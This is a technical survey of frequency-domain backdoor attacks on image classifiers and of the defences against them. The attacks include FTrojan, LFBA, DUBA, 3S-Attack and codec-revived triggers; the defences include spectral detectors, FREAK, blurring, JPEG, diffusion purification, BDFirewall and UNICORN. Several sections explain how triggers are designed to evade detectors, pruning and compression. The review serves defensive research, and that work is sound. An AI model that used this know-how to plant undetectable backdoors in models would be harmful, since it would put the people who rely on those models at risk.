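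An AUC that low means that MNA almost always scored backdoored networks as cleaner than clean ones, and reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.92. After Zeng and colleagues added smooth triggers to its training data, the AUC rose to 0.694, but MNA's detection accuracy was only 42.85%. That is almost exactly three sevenths, so the test may have involved very few networks. The case study shows that MNA depends on the triggers in its training data, but the numbers are too odd to judge how much retraining would help.

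### Searching the spectrum for outliers

Wang and colleagues, who developed FTrojan, tested a defence that needs no example triggers. They transformed the training images to the frequency domain, normalised the coefficients, and used three standard outlier detectors (isolation forest, variational autoencoder and COPOD) to rank the images from most to least unusual. With 5% of the images poisoned, 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images were poisoned, about what a random ranking would give.

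The likely reason is that these methods judge a whole spectrum at once. FTrojan alters two of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel of a block, while a noisy or highly textured photograph has hundreds of unusual ones. The result therefore shows that FTrojan images are not unusual overall, but not that the trigger is hard to find in the spectrum.

A defender who averaged each coefficient over the whole dataset should easily find FTrojan's trigger. FTrojan adds 30 to the chosen coefficients in 5% of images, which raises their average by 1.5. In clean data, that average should be close to zero if a photograph and its mirror image are about equally likely. This is because mirroring an image left to right reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd horizontal frequency, and both of FTrojan's bands, (15,15) and (31,31), have one. Even if the coefficients had a standard deviation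 of 30 between images, the standard error of the average over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would be only about 0.13, less than a tenth of the shift.

This test relies on the trigger being a fixed addition at frequencies where photographs vary little. It would be much weaker at low frequencies, where photographs vary far more. Traffic signs are not symmetrical, so for them the defender would need a clean set for comparison.

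The Spectral Signatures defence looks for outliers among a network's internal features and, despite its name, does not examine image frequencies. Prodhan and colleagues found that it performed close to chance against two of the three models they attacked with FreqDoor.

### FREAK and the frequencies a network relies on

In *Don't FREAK Out*, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023) proposed FREAK, a detector that uses both the image and the network. It builds on the observation that a backdoored network relies on different frequencies when a trigger is present. Much as Grad-CAM measures the influence of image regions, FREAK measures how strongly the predicted class's score depends on the strength of each Fourier component. It then marks the 5,000 most influential components on a map.

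To judge a new image, the defender needs to know what a normal map looks like:

1. Average the maps of 32 clean images to get a reference.
2. Measure how far the maps of another 128 clean images lie from the reference, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other.
3. Fit a normal distribution to those distances and calculate the log-likelihood of each one, which is high for typical distances and low for unusual ones.
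4. Flag a new image if its log-likelihood is more than one standard deviation from the average for clean images.

The table shows the results on ImageNet with a ResNet18 network.

| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and Ghanem's Fourier attack | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FTrojan | 100.00% | 1.39% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| BadNets | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| SIG | 84.51% | 4.74% |
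| Blend | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet | 2.34% | 1.95% |

FREAK detected all three frequency-domain attacks and two of the four pixel attacks, which is more than it was designed to do. It rarely detected the other two pixel attacks, WaNet and Blend. The supplement to *Don't FREAK Out* reports similar detection rates for the frequency attacks on a larger network, with 91.20% for FIBA and over 99% for the other two. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the weaker result on FIBA to its low-frequency trigger, since clean networks also rely on low frequencies. The same reasoning would explain the result on Blend, whose trigger is an ordinary picture.

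The paper gives the poisoning rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another. Its FTrojan trigger also seems to differ from the original, because the listed coordinates, such as (111,111), only make sense for a transform of the whole 224-pixel image, not of 32-pixel blocks.

The low false-alarm rates on ImageNet may not carry over to other data. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the rule in step 4 would flag about 12% of clean images. The ImageNet rates are well below this, probably because a few extreme distances widen the fitted distribution. *Checkerboard* tested FREAK on CIFAR-10, where FREAK flagged 13.86% of clean images, close to the calculated rate, and detected only 49.05% of triggered ones.

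### A search for low-frequency triggers

An attacker can try to evade a detector of high-frequency traces by putting the trigger at low frequencies. FTrojan's weak results in the low bands show that a trigger placed there by hand may fail, so Qiao and colleagues use a search to choose it. Their attack, LFBA, changes three DCT coefficients in the lowest 18.3% of the spectrum. The search picks which coefficients to change and by how much, within a limit. It scores each candidate on how well a partly trained network learns the trigger and how much the triggered image differs from the original.

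Qiao and colleagues call the search simulated annealing, an evolutionary algorithm. Standard simulated annealing accepts worse candidates often at the start and rarely at the end, to avoid getting stuck. Their printed procedure draws each candidate at random and keeps only the best one, so it is closer to random search. The success of such a simple search suggests that usable low-frequency triggers are not rare.

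With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was above 99% on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 99.88%, with a clean accuracy of 92.91% against 93.14% for an unattacked network. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was 44.31 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 1.6 brightness levels, fainter than the change FTrojan makes.

LFBA stayed below Neural Cleanse's threshold on every dataset. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's spread over the whole image. As with FTrojan, Neural Cleanse's search method is a more likely cause, since a mask with an L1 norm of roughly 12 to 22 could approximately imitate the CIFAR-10 trigger. Under STRIP, images with the LFBA trigger had nearly the same entropies as clean images, and their Grad-CAM heat maps looked normal. The attack also survived fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, and Qiao and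 colleagues designed it to survive image filters and compression.

The evidence that LFBA evades frequency-based detection is weaker. Qiao and colleagues plotted the average spectrum of 10,000 triggered images beside that of clean images. FTrojan's spectrum has two visible spikes and FIBA's has a shift in colour, while LFBA's looks like the clean spectrum. They conclude that frequency inspection is ineffective, but unlike Zeng and colleagues, they did not train a classifier on the spectra, which could use differences that don't show up in a heat map. LFBA would probably pass Zeng and colleagues' original detector, which learned from alterations with high-frequency traces, but the plots don't show whether a retrained one would catch it.

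### DUBA and its smoothing steps

In *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind STRIP) aim for a trigger that is invisible both to people and in the spectrum. They criticise Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger for leaving visible marks on the image. Their attack, DUBA, keeps a high-frequency trigger and then tries to smooth away its traces.

The trigger is the fine detail of a fixed picture, a dog's ear. DUBA extracts it with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and several layers of detail, and mixes it into the detail layers of the clean image. It then makes three further changes:

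1. It takes the Fourier transform of the result and replaces the amplitudes with those of the clean image, keeping only the altered phases.
2. It mixes this image with the clean one after applying the DCT twice.
3. It removes the trigger from randomly chosen pixels, and from pixels that are almost black or white, where it would be easier to see.

The second change does less than the DUBA team suggests. They point out that, because the DCT is linear, mixing two images after one DCT is the same as mixing their pixels directly, and they apply it twice to get a "deeper" fusion. But two linear transforms in a row are still linear. If u is the image after the Fourier step, x is the clean image and λ is the mixing weight, working through their two steps gives

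$$\lambda\big(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)x\big)+(1-\lambda)x=\lambda^2u+(1-\lambda^2)x$$

With their setting of λ = 0.7, this blends 49% of the altered image with 51% of the clean one. So the DCT step halves the trigger's strength, which an attacker could do without any transform. The results for other values of λ fit this reading. The ASR fell from 99.98% at 0.7 to 20% at 0.1, where only 1% of the trigger would remain.

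DUBA also uses a weaker trigger in training than in the attack, so the poisoned training images are harder to notice. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the ASR was 99.98% and clean accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.91% without an attack. The PSNR was 37.98 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 3.2 levels, a larger change than FTrojan's.

The team tested DUBA against Grad-CAM, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning and Zeng and colleagues' spectral detector. Neural Cleanse gave DUBA an anomaly index of 1.22, against 4.28 for BadNets. Under STRIP, the entropies of DUBA images were close to those of clean images. The backdoor survived until fine-pruning had removed nearly 96% of the neurons. The spectral detector caught 49.96% of DUBA images, against 91.72% for BadNets and 58.2% for FIBA.

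The DUBA paper treats a detection rate below 50% as successful evasion. That threshold would be right if the detector also flagged half of all clean images, but the paper's detection rates for BadNets and Blend are close to those Zeng and colleagues reported, and their detector flagged only 2.3% of clean images on CIFAR-10. If the false-positive rate is similarly low here, a defender who rejected flagged images at test time would stop about half of the attacks and lose few clean images. Filtering the training data would help less, since many backdoors work with far less poisoned data than attackers typically use.

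### 3S-Attack

In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) added a third aim, that triggered images should also produce normal-looking features inside the network. They build the trigger from a real image of the target class. They train a clean network and use Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the parts of the image that the network relies on. They multiply the image by the heat map, which dims the background, and compare the DCTs of the original and dimmed versions. The frequencies that barely change become the trigger, with the original image's coefficients as their values.

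The attacker poisons another image by moving its coefficients at those frequencies part of the way towards the stored values, then limiting how much any pixel can change. The trigger occupies 1% to 5% of the spectrum and has no regular shape, and the pixel changes depend on the image.

Yin and colleagues' selection rule may not work as they intend, because it may choose many frequencies that matter little for recognising the object. Their algorithm keeps a frequency if the absolute difference between the two coefficients is small. A coefficient that is close to zero in both versions passes easily, and most high-frequency coefficients of a photograph are close to zero. Elsewhere they describe a percentage similarity, which would not have this problem.

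3S-Attack's ASR ranged from 89.29% on CIFAR-10 to 97.42% on Animal-10, a set of larger animal photographs. Its ASR and its CIFAR-10 PSNR of 35.65 decibels are both lower than those of LFBA and DUBA. But it did best against the spectral detector, which caught 1.46% of triggered traffic signs and 0.98% of triggered animal photographs. The detector also appears to have flagged 1.46% of clean traffic signs, so it could not distinguish triggered signs from clean ones.

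Yin and colleagues report that the detector caught over 98% of FIBA images, against 58.2% in the DUBA paper. Their version of FIBA is much stronger, typically changing traffic-sign images by about 47 levels compared with 8 for the DUBA team's, which could account for the gap. The detector also caught 68.95% of WaNet images in one study and 4% to 6% in the other, but strength can't explain that difference because WaNet's PSNR is similar in both papers. Yin and colleagues describe training the detector on known triggers, whereas Zeng and colleagues used generic alterations, so the two teams may have tested rather different detectors under the same name.

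STRIP, Grad-CAM and fine-pruning also failed against 3S-Attack, but two defences worked at least partly. Neural Cleanse flagged the target label on traffic signs but not on animal photographs, where the index was 1.73, below the threshold. Activation Clustering, which checks whether the images in a class fall into two groups by the neurons they activate, identified the target class on both datasets.

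| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 | PSNR on CIFAR-10 | Evidence on frequency-based detection | Defences that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trigger | 97.25% | Not given | 82.49% accuracy after retraining on it | The retrained detector |
| LFBA | 99.88% | 44.31 dB | Average spectra look alike | None of those tested |
| DUBA | 99.98% | 37.98 dB | Detector caught 49.96% | The spectral detector, for about half of the images |
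| 3S-Attack | 89.29% | 35.65 dB | Detector caught 1.46% (GTSRB) and 0.98% (Animal-10) | Activation Clustering, and Neural Cleanse on GTSRB |

### What a spectral detector assumes

A detector trained on spectra does not need the trigger to be small, local or visible, so it avoids the assumption behind patch-based defences. But it does assume that a trigger changes the spectrum in a way that resembles its training examples, which for Zeng and colleagues' original detector were rectangles, noise, shadows and blends. FREAK needs no example triggers, but it assumes that the backdoor makes the network rely on unusual frequencies, and WaNet and Blend do this too weakly for FREAK to detect them.

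Experiments outside Zeng and colleagues' paper also suggest that a detector can miss triggers even when it examines the frequency domain. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) trained a linear detector on Fourier features in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*. It recognised the pattern in its training data, but scored 52.5%, close to chance, on a variant of FTrojan.

Retraining on a new trigger helps, as the 82.49% for the smooth trigger shows, but the defender has to know or guess what to train on. The attacker can choose among many frequencies and strengths after the detector is fixed, but a trigger made to pass the spectral check may become visible in the image or easier to find by other means. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse caught 3S-Attack by searching for a small mask, whereas the spectral detector alone would have missed it.

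## Removing a trigger from the input without locating it

Februus has to find a trigger before it can repaint that region, and a spectral detector has to recognise a triggered image before the defender can reject it. A defender can avoid both steps by slightly altering every image before the classifier receives it. The alteration should destroy weak signals but leave the picture recognisable. This can work even when the trigger is spread over the whole image, but only if the trigger is more fragile than the content the classifier relies on.

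### Blurring and other fixed filters

Wang and colleagues tested three standard filters against FTrojan. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A Wiener filter also averages, but smooths flat areas more than busy ones. BM3D groups similar patches from across the image and discards faint detail they don't share. Without a filter, FTrojan's ASR was 99.25% on traffic signs and 99.97% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy losses below are relative to an unattacked network without a filter.

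| Filter | ASR, GTSRB | Accuracy lost, GTSRB | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 8.45% | 6.39 points | 26.38% | 17.40 points |
| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 6.40% | 8.00 points | 19.48% | 33.91 points |
| Wiener, 3 by 3 | 3.54% | 4.33 points | 9.16% | 16.88 points |
| Wiener, 5 by 5 | 3.08% | 7.41 points | 5.84% | 26.08 points |
| BM3D, weaker setting | 4.42% | 4.89 points | 15.84% | 4.78 points |
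| BM3D, stronger setting | 10.82% | 5.67 points | 19.33% | 5.72 points |

Some of the remaining ASR comes from ordinary misclassification. With the 5 by 5 Wiener filter, the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 39% of clean images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 4% of images would be assigned to the target class without any trigger, which accounts for most of the 5.84% ASR. By the same estimate, ordinary errors account for only about 3 points of the 26.38% ASR left by the 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, so the backdoor still works on some images after that filter.

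A short calculation shows why. Suppose the Gaussian filter uses the common weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in each direction. It then multiplies the DCT coefficient at (p,q) of a 32-by-32 image by

$$\cos^2\!\frac{\pi p}{64}\;\cos^2\!\frac{\pi q}{64}$$

At (31,31) this factor is about 0.000006, so the filter erases FTrojan's fast ripple. At (15,15) it is 0.30, which reduces the trigger there from magnitude 30 to 9. The filter also weakens the image's own detail, to 30% of its strength at (15,15) and 73% at (8,8). In a 32-pixel photograph, a bird's beak or a car's wheel may be only a few pixels wide, so its shape depends on those frequencies.

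### How much of the lost accuracy is avoidable

Wang and colleagues tested filtering on only one small network (six convolutional layers) and 32-pixel images, which can't establish their conclusion that filtering involves a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The training data is also the only data they describe filtering. If the test images stayed sharp, the network was tested on a kind of image it had never trained on.

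Using a larger network doesn't by itself prevent filtering from lowering accuracy. Qiao and colleagues, who designed the low-frequency attack LFBA, applied the same filters to test images for a PreAct-ResNet18 network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images. The 3 by 3 Gaussian filter lowered the network's accuracy by 24.7 points, a larger drop than the small network's.

| Processing of test images | Clean accuracy, FTrojan network | ASR, FTrojan | ASR, LFBA | ASR, BadNets patch |
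|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.53% | 99.82% | 99.88% | 98.78% |
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 67.80% | 6.47% | 98.52% | 15.11% |
| Wiener, 3 by 3 | 69.11% | 10.54% | 98.22% | 96.02% |
| BM3D, weaker setting | 87.34% | 15.84% | 99.09% | 98.44% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.22% | 9.36% | 89.75% | 97.85% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 79.66% | 8.58% | 75.93% | 92.59% |

FTrojan's ASR under BM3D matches Wang and colleagues' table to two decimal places at both settings, although the networks differ, so it would be unwise to count this result as an independent replication. The other rows do support the main finding that ordinary image processing removes FTrojan's trigger.

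Some triggers survive such processing. LFBA's trigger is fainter than FTrojan's, but its frequencies are low enough to pass through a blur. The patch survives every method except the Gaussian filter, because its contrast is much higher than that of the detail these methods discard. FreqDoor, which also uses low frequencies, survived both JPEG compression and blurring.

Image size probably explains more of the lost accuracy than network size does. FTrojan's ripples are two and four pixels long in an image of any size, but a wheel that spans four pixels in a 32-pixel photograph spans 28 in a 224-pixel one. In the larger photograph, a 3 by 3 filter would remove the ripples and barely change the wheel. Wang and colleagues did not report filter results for their large images, which would have tested this directly.

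### JPEG compression

JPEG costs less accuracy than blurring because it removes weak coefficients and keeps strong ones. An encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and applies the DCT. It then divides every coefficient c by a step size s and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies back, which gives

$$\hat c=s\cdot\text{round}(c/s)$$

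Any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. A strong edge may have coefficients in the hundreds, and rounding changes them only slightly.

JPEG's quantisation steps are larger for high frequencies and for colour, where FTrojan puts its trigger. In the example table that most encoders use, the step for high-frequency colour is 99 at quality 50, about 50 at quality 75 and about 20 at quality 90. FTrojan adds two waves of magnitude 30 to a 32-by-32 block. Each wave has an energy of 900 spread over sixteen JPEG blocks, so a typical block gets about 56, which means a coefficient of at most 7.5. This is less than half a step even at quality 90, so on its own it rounds to zero. Many encoders also halve the resolution of the colour channels first, which averages away the higher-frequency wave.

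This fits Qiao and colleagues' results, in which quality 90 lowered FTrojan's attack success rate to 9.36% and reduced accuracy by 3.3 points. Quality 50 reduced accuracy by 12.9 points and barely lowered the attack success rate further.

### Backdoors that fail under compression, and how attackers revive them

Images are usually stored and sent as compressed files, and this compression can also stop a backdoor from forming. In a 2026 study of lossy compression, Li and colleagues passed clean and poisoned images through the same codec before training. They resized all images to 64 by 64 pixels. After JPEG compression, FTrojan's ASR on a ResNet18 was 10.82% on CIFAR-10, 30.02% on traffic signs and 30.23% on face photographs. An unattacked network trained on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 still reached 91.74% accuracy, so the loss is modest when training and test images are processed the same way.

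WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding a faint pattern, kept an ASR of 72% to 77% under JPEG with the same network.

An attacker who controls the encoder can make the failed attacks work again. Some codecs allow region-of-interest coding, in which the sender uses more bits for chosen parts of an image. Li and colleagues built a mask from the high-frequency content of each poisoned image, so that the codec kept more detail where the trigger was likely to be. The victim decodes the file with a standard decoder and notices nothing unusual. To stop the mask from becoming a trigger, the researchers compressed each clean image with a mask taken from a random poisoned one. With a neural-network codec and a ResNet18, FTrojan's ASR rose from 12.53% to 94.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.61% to 89.34% on traffic signs.

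Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the original trigger surviving, but their control experiment only partly supports that explanation. When they left out FTrojan's trigger but kept the masks, the ASR fell from 83.77% to 42.13%, so about half of the effect remained. The revived images are also larger, averaging 1.036 kilobytes against 0.789 for standard compression with another neural codec.

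A defender can respond by compressing the images again. On traffic signs, a second JPEG pass at quality 75 lowered the revived attack's success rate from 89.34% to 17.87%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 97.43% to 93.08%.

Recompression works less well against a trigger designed for compression. In Li and colleagues' Compression-Adapted Attack, the attacker has the encoder give more bits to alternate squares of a checkerboard instead of adding a pattern. The decoded image is slightly sharper in those squares, and the network learns this arrangement as the trigger. With a ResNet18, the ASR was 100% on all three datasets. After recompression at quality 75, it was still 95.65% for a 2 by 2 checkerboard and 88.87% for an 8 by 8 one. Blurring the training images with a 7 by 7 filter left it at 96.21% and 80.73%, respectively. The fine detail is fragile, but the arrangement of sharper and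 softer squares is coarse enough to survive substantial blurring.

The linear detector on Fourier features that scored 52.5% on a variant of FTrojan comes from the same study, and that variant was the revived attack. Li and colleagues also tried other pairings of training and test triggers. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for triggered and clean images, so guessing gives 50%.

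| Trigger in the training images | Trigger in the test images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 checkerboard | 2 by 2 checkerboard | 86.9% |
| 8 by 8 checkerboard | 8 by 8 checkerboard | 71.0% |
| 8 by 8 checkerboard | 2 by 2 checkerboard | 60.5% |
| Revived FTrojan | Revived FTrojan | 58.7% |
| 8 by 8 checkerboard | Revived FTrojan | 52.5% |

A mismatch between training and test triggers clearly hurts the detector, but it isn't the main reason for the 52.5% score. A detector trained on revived FTrojan images scored only 58.7% on other images of the same kind. Compression had probably blurred the two spikes that make FTrojan easy to see in an uncompressed spectrum, and a linear classifier may be too simple to detect what was left.

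### Adding noise and restoring the picture

Blurring and compression permanently remove detail from an image. Newer defences try to restore it with a generative model trained on ordinary images. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces ZIP, which applies a transformation such as blurring and then restores the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images in many small steps. ZIP does not need access to the classifier's weights, so it suits someone who pays to use a classifier over the internet.

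Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, use noise instead of blur. They measured ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that faint triggers stop working after a little noise, while triggers that withstand noise tend to be easy to see. Their defence has a step for each kind:

1. Add weak noise to the whole image and let a diffusion model remove it. This should destroy faint triggers wherever they are.
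2. Compare the result with the original image pixel by pixel. A visible patch should have changed more than its surroundings, because the diffusion model has learned to produce ordinary pictures.
3. Add much stronger noise where the two images differ, and restore the image again.

Only the last two steps look for a region, and a frequency trigger has to be dealt with in step 1. The noise follows the usual rule for diffusion models:

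$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

Here x₀ is the image, z is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. Yang and colleagues prove that noise never makes triggered and clean images easier to tell apart. They measure the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For one image and its triggered copy, it works out as

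$$\text{KL}=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\cdot\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2}$$

where δ is the pixel change that the trigger makes. Only the total energy of the change appears in this formula. It doesn't matter whether the energy is in one corner, in one frequency or spread over everything, so noise is a defence with no built-in assumption about the trigger's domain.

However, the theorem holds for any pair of images, even one of a cat and one of a truck, so it doesn't show that the trigger disappears before the content does. Whether it does depends on the trigger having much less energy than the features the classifier uses.

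The formula also suggests that weak noise alone wouldn't hide FTrojan's trigger. SampDetox's step 1 uses 20 diffusion steps by default, which adds noise of about 10 brightness levels to each pixel under the original diffusion noise schedule. That is well above FTrojan's typical change of 2.3, but a classifier can combine evidence from all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, which puts the trigger about 13 standard deviations above the noise. The diffusion model therefore has to remove much of the trigger itself, by treating the leftover ripple as noise and smoothing it away.

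Triggers are harder to remove from larger images. A trigger with the same typical change per pixel has 25 times as much energy in a 160×160 image as in a 32×32 one, while the noise in each pixel stays the same.

### Estimating the trigger and subtracting it

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall* (a different team from the one behind the compression study), added a step for triggers that are too strong for light noise but too spread out to cut away. Each image goes through three stages:

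1. One network marks pixels that don't belong in the picture, such as a sticker, and another repaints them.
2. A further network estimates any pattern laid faintly over the whole image, and the defence subtracts the estimate.
3. The defence adds light noise and removes it with 20 diffusion steps.

In the second stage, the network learns to treat the photograph as noise and the trigger as the signal, the reverse of usual image cleaning. The reasoning is that photographs are more predictable than triggers. BDFirewall trained the network on clean images with artificial patterns blended in at a weight between 0.1 and 0.4, and taught it to output nothing for images without a pattern.

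SIG, the sine-wave attack, kept an ASR of 98.88% on CIFAR-10 when only the noise stage was running. Subtraction alone lowered it to 14.94%, and the two stages together lowered it to 2.71%. Light noise was enough to lower the ASR to 1.35% for WaNet and 1.02% for BppAttack, which hides its trigger in slightly coarser colour values. Adding the noise before subtraction, instead of after it, raised SIG's ASR from 1.95% to 26.00%.

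### Results on frequency triggers

The best comparison uses Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger, which has no high-frequency traces. Miah and Bi (2026) also tested their own defence, *Lite-BD*, against it. Lite-BD shrinks the image and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If the classifier's label doesn't change, Lite-BD removes one band of Fourier frequencies at a time and reruns the classifier after each removal.

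| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 (Miah and Bi) | ASR, CIFAR-10 (BDFirewall team) | ASR, 160-pixel photographs (BDFirewall team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.27% | 96.21% |
| ZIP | 74.8% | 77.91% | 97.61% |
| SampDetox | 40.0% | 44.16% | 96.80% |
| Lite-BD | 1.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| BDFirewall | Not tested | 4.41% | 1.24% |

The two teams' figures for ZIP and SampDetox agree closely, which makes them more credible than most numbers in this literature. Both defences perform poorly against the smooth trigger on small images and have no effect on larger ones. The noise formula predicts that they would do worse on larger images, though the teams also used different diffusion models for different datasets.

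Light noise was enough to counter WaveAttack, which hides its trigger in the detail layers of a wavelet transform. ZIP, SampDetox and BDFirewall all lowered its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90.84% to about 3%.

BDFirewall's effect on clean accuracy supports the point about image size. For the smooth-trigger network, clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 (from 93.19% to 88.27%) but by only 1.1 on the 160-pixel photographs (from 88.22% to 87.12%). BDFirewall takes 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.40 for SampDetox and 7.49 for ZIP, but it is still about 30 times slower than running the classifier alone.

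Lite-BD's decision rule keeps an altered image whenever the alteration changes the classifier's label, on the assumption that a changed label means a destroyed trigger. But if the classifier already labels a clean image correctly, any change of label is a mistake, and the rule keeps the mislabelled image. This may explain why accuracy on the smooth-trigger network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, fell from 95.0% to 76.5%.

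None of the attacks in these comparisons adds a constant to a few DCT coefficients, as FTrojan and LFBA do. FTrojan would probably fail, since its trigger is faint and lies where photographs have little content. Testing LFBA would be more informative, because its typical change of 1.6 brightness levels is far fainter than the overlays that BDFirewall's second stage trained on, and its low-frequency waves look more like ordinary shading than like noise.

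### What the trigger still has to be like

BDFirewall's networks have to learn what clean images look like, and by default they train on the same kind of images as the classifier. When networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, protected a CIFAR-10 classifier, clean accuracy fell by a further 5.3 points on average. SIG's ASR rose from 1.95% to 8.41% and the smooth trigger's from 4.41% to 7.82%. The defence would presumably work less well on images further from its training data, such as medical scans.

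Removal also requires that the trigger not be ordinary image content. BDFirewall failed against a backdoor that fires on green cars, because a green car looks normal and there is no pattern to subtract. The BDFirewall paper describes such attacks as rare, since they work only on images that contain the chosen feature.

An attacker who knows the defence can look for a trigger that survives it. Li and colleagues tried this in their compression study with Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct. They optimised its trigger through a simulated copy of one neural codec, which raised its ASR on traffic signs from 23.54% to 67.53% when the training data went through that codec. The same trigger reached only 11.07% with a different codec. Varying the processing or keeping it secret would therefore make such a trigger harder to prepare, although a single pair of codecs is weak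 evidence for how much harder.

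## Reconstructing triggers without fixing the domain in advance

A defender who cleans every input still doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or which label the attacker chose. Trigger inversion can reveal both. The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI, in which teams competed to detect backdoored models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it requires a lot of computation.

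Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern act on pixels, so they can't properly describe a trigger whose pixel change varies from image to image. Later methods either find a suitable space during the search or constrain the trigger's effect inside the network instead of its appearance.

### A mask and a pattern in another space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep Neural Cleanse's formula but first carry the image into another space with an invertible map φ:

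$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

The mask m and the pattern t now act on φ(x) instead of on the pixels of the image x. The inverse map φ⁻¹ turns the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse.

To describe FTrojan, let φ convert the image to YUV and then apply the DCT. If X is one of the coefficients to which FTrojan adds 30, a mask value of 0.01 and a pattern value of 3,000 turn it into

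$$0.99\,X+0.01\times3{,}000=0.99\,X+30$$

This matches FTrojan's change, except that it also shrinks the original coefficient by 1%. The pattern value can be this large because DCT coefficients, unlike pixels, can be far above 255. The mask needs two non-zero entries per altered channel, or one if the attacker uses a single band. With two altered channels and two bands, that is four of the 3,072 entries for a 32-by-32 colour image. In pixel space, the same trigger needs a non-zero mask value at all 1,024 pixels.

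Attacks whose pixel change depends on the image also fit the definition, and some fit it exactly.

| Attack | Map φ | Mask | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | None | 1 on 16 pixels | White |
| FTrojan | YUV conversion, then DCT | 0.01 on four coefficients | About 3,000 |
| Hammoud and Ghanem | Fourier transform | 1 on the chosen frequencies | The new coefficients |
| FIBA | Fourier amplitude and phase | 0.15 on low-frequency amplitudes | The trigger picture's amplitudes |

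However, the definition is so general that it rules out nothing by itself. Suppose φ appends one extra number to the image, always 0, and φ⁻¹ returns the plain image if that number is 0 and a triggered image if it is 1. This pair meets the requirement that φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x. A mask with a single entry, which sets the extra number to 1, can then produce any trigger, including one that repaints the whole picture. A small mask therefore means little when the space is unrestricted, so the search needs other constraints.

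### How UNICORN searches

UNICORN uses two U-Nets, P and Q, in place of φ and φ⁻¹. A U-Net is a neural network that takes in an image and produces another of the same size. For each possible target label, the search adjusts the weights of both networks together with the mask and the pattern, until the classifier gives that label to clean images with the reconstructed trigger. It also has to meet four constraints:

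- **Invertibility.** Passing an image through P and then Q must return nearly the same image, with an error below 0.01.
- **Mask size.** The mask may take up at most 10% of the transformed space.
- **Visual similarity.** The structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and triggered images must exceed 0.85. Identical images score 1.
- **Separation.** The activations that the trigger causes must decide the label regardless of the image's other activations.

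For the separation constraint, UNICORN splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer into a first part h and a second part g. A second mask m′ selects about 10% of the activations at the split. The search takes those activations from a triggered image x̃, fills the remaining positions with activations from a different clean image x′, and checks whether g still gives the target label y_t:

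$$L_{\text{dis}}=L\big(g(m'\odot h(\tilde x),\,(1-m')\odot h(x')),\,y_t\big)+\lVert m'\rVert$$

L is the classification error. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on a ResNet18 with a known patch trigger. They swapped the normal activations for those of 100 random clean images, and the network still gave the target label 95.32% of the time.

In practice, each constraint becomes a penalty added to the classification error. The penalties have weights of 200, 10, 10 and 1, in the order listed above, and each weight falls to zero while its constraint holds.

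### What the reconstructed triggers achieved

The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with nine network architectures and ten clean images per class. The reconstructed triggers had an average success rate of 95.60% on images that the search had not used. The table compares UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
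|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blended picture | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| SIG (sine wave) | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| Three Instagram filters | 63.63% to 73.93% | 94.57% to 97.50% |
| WaNet (warping) | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack (coarser colours) | 55.83% | 99.33% |

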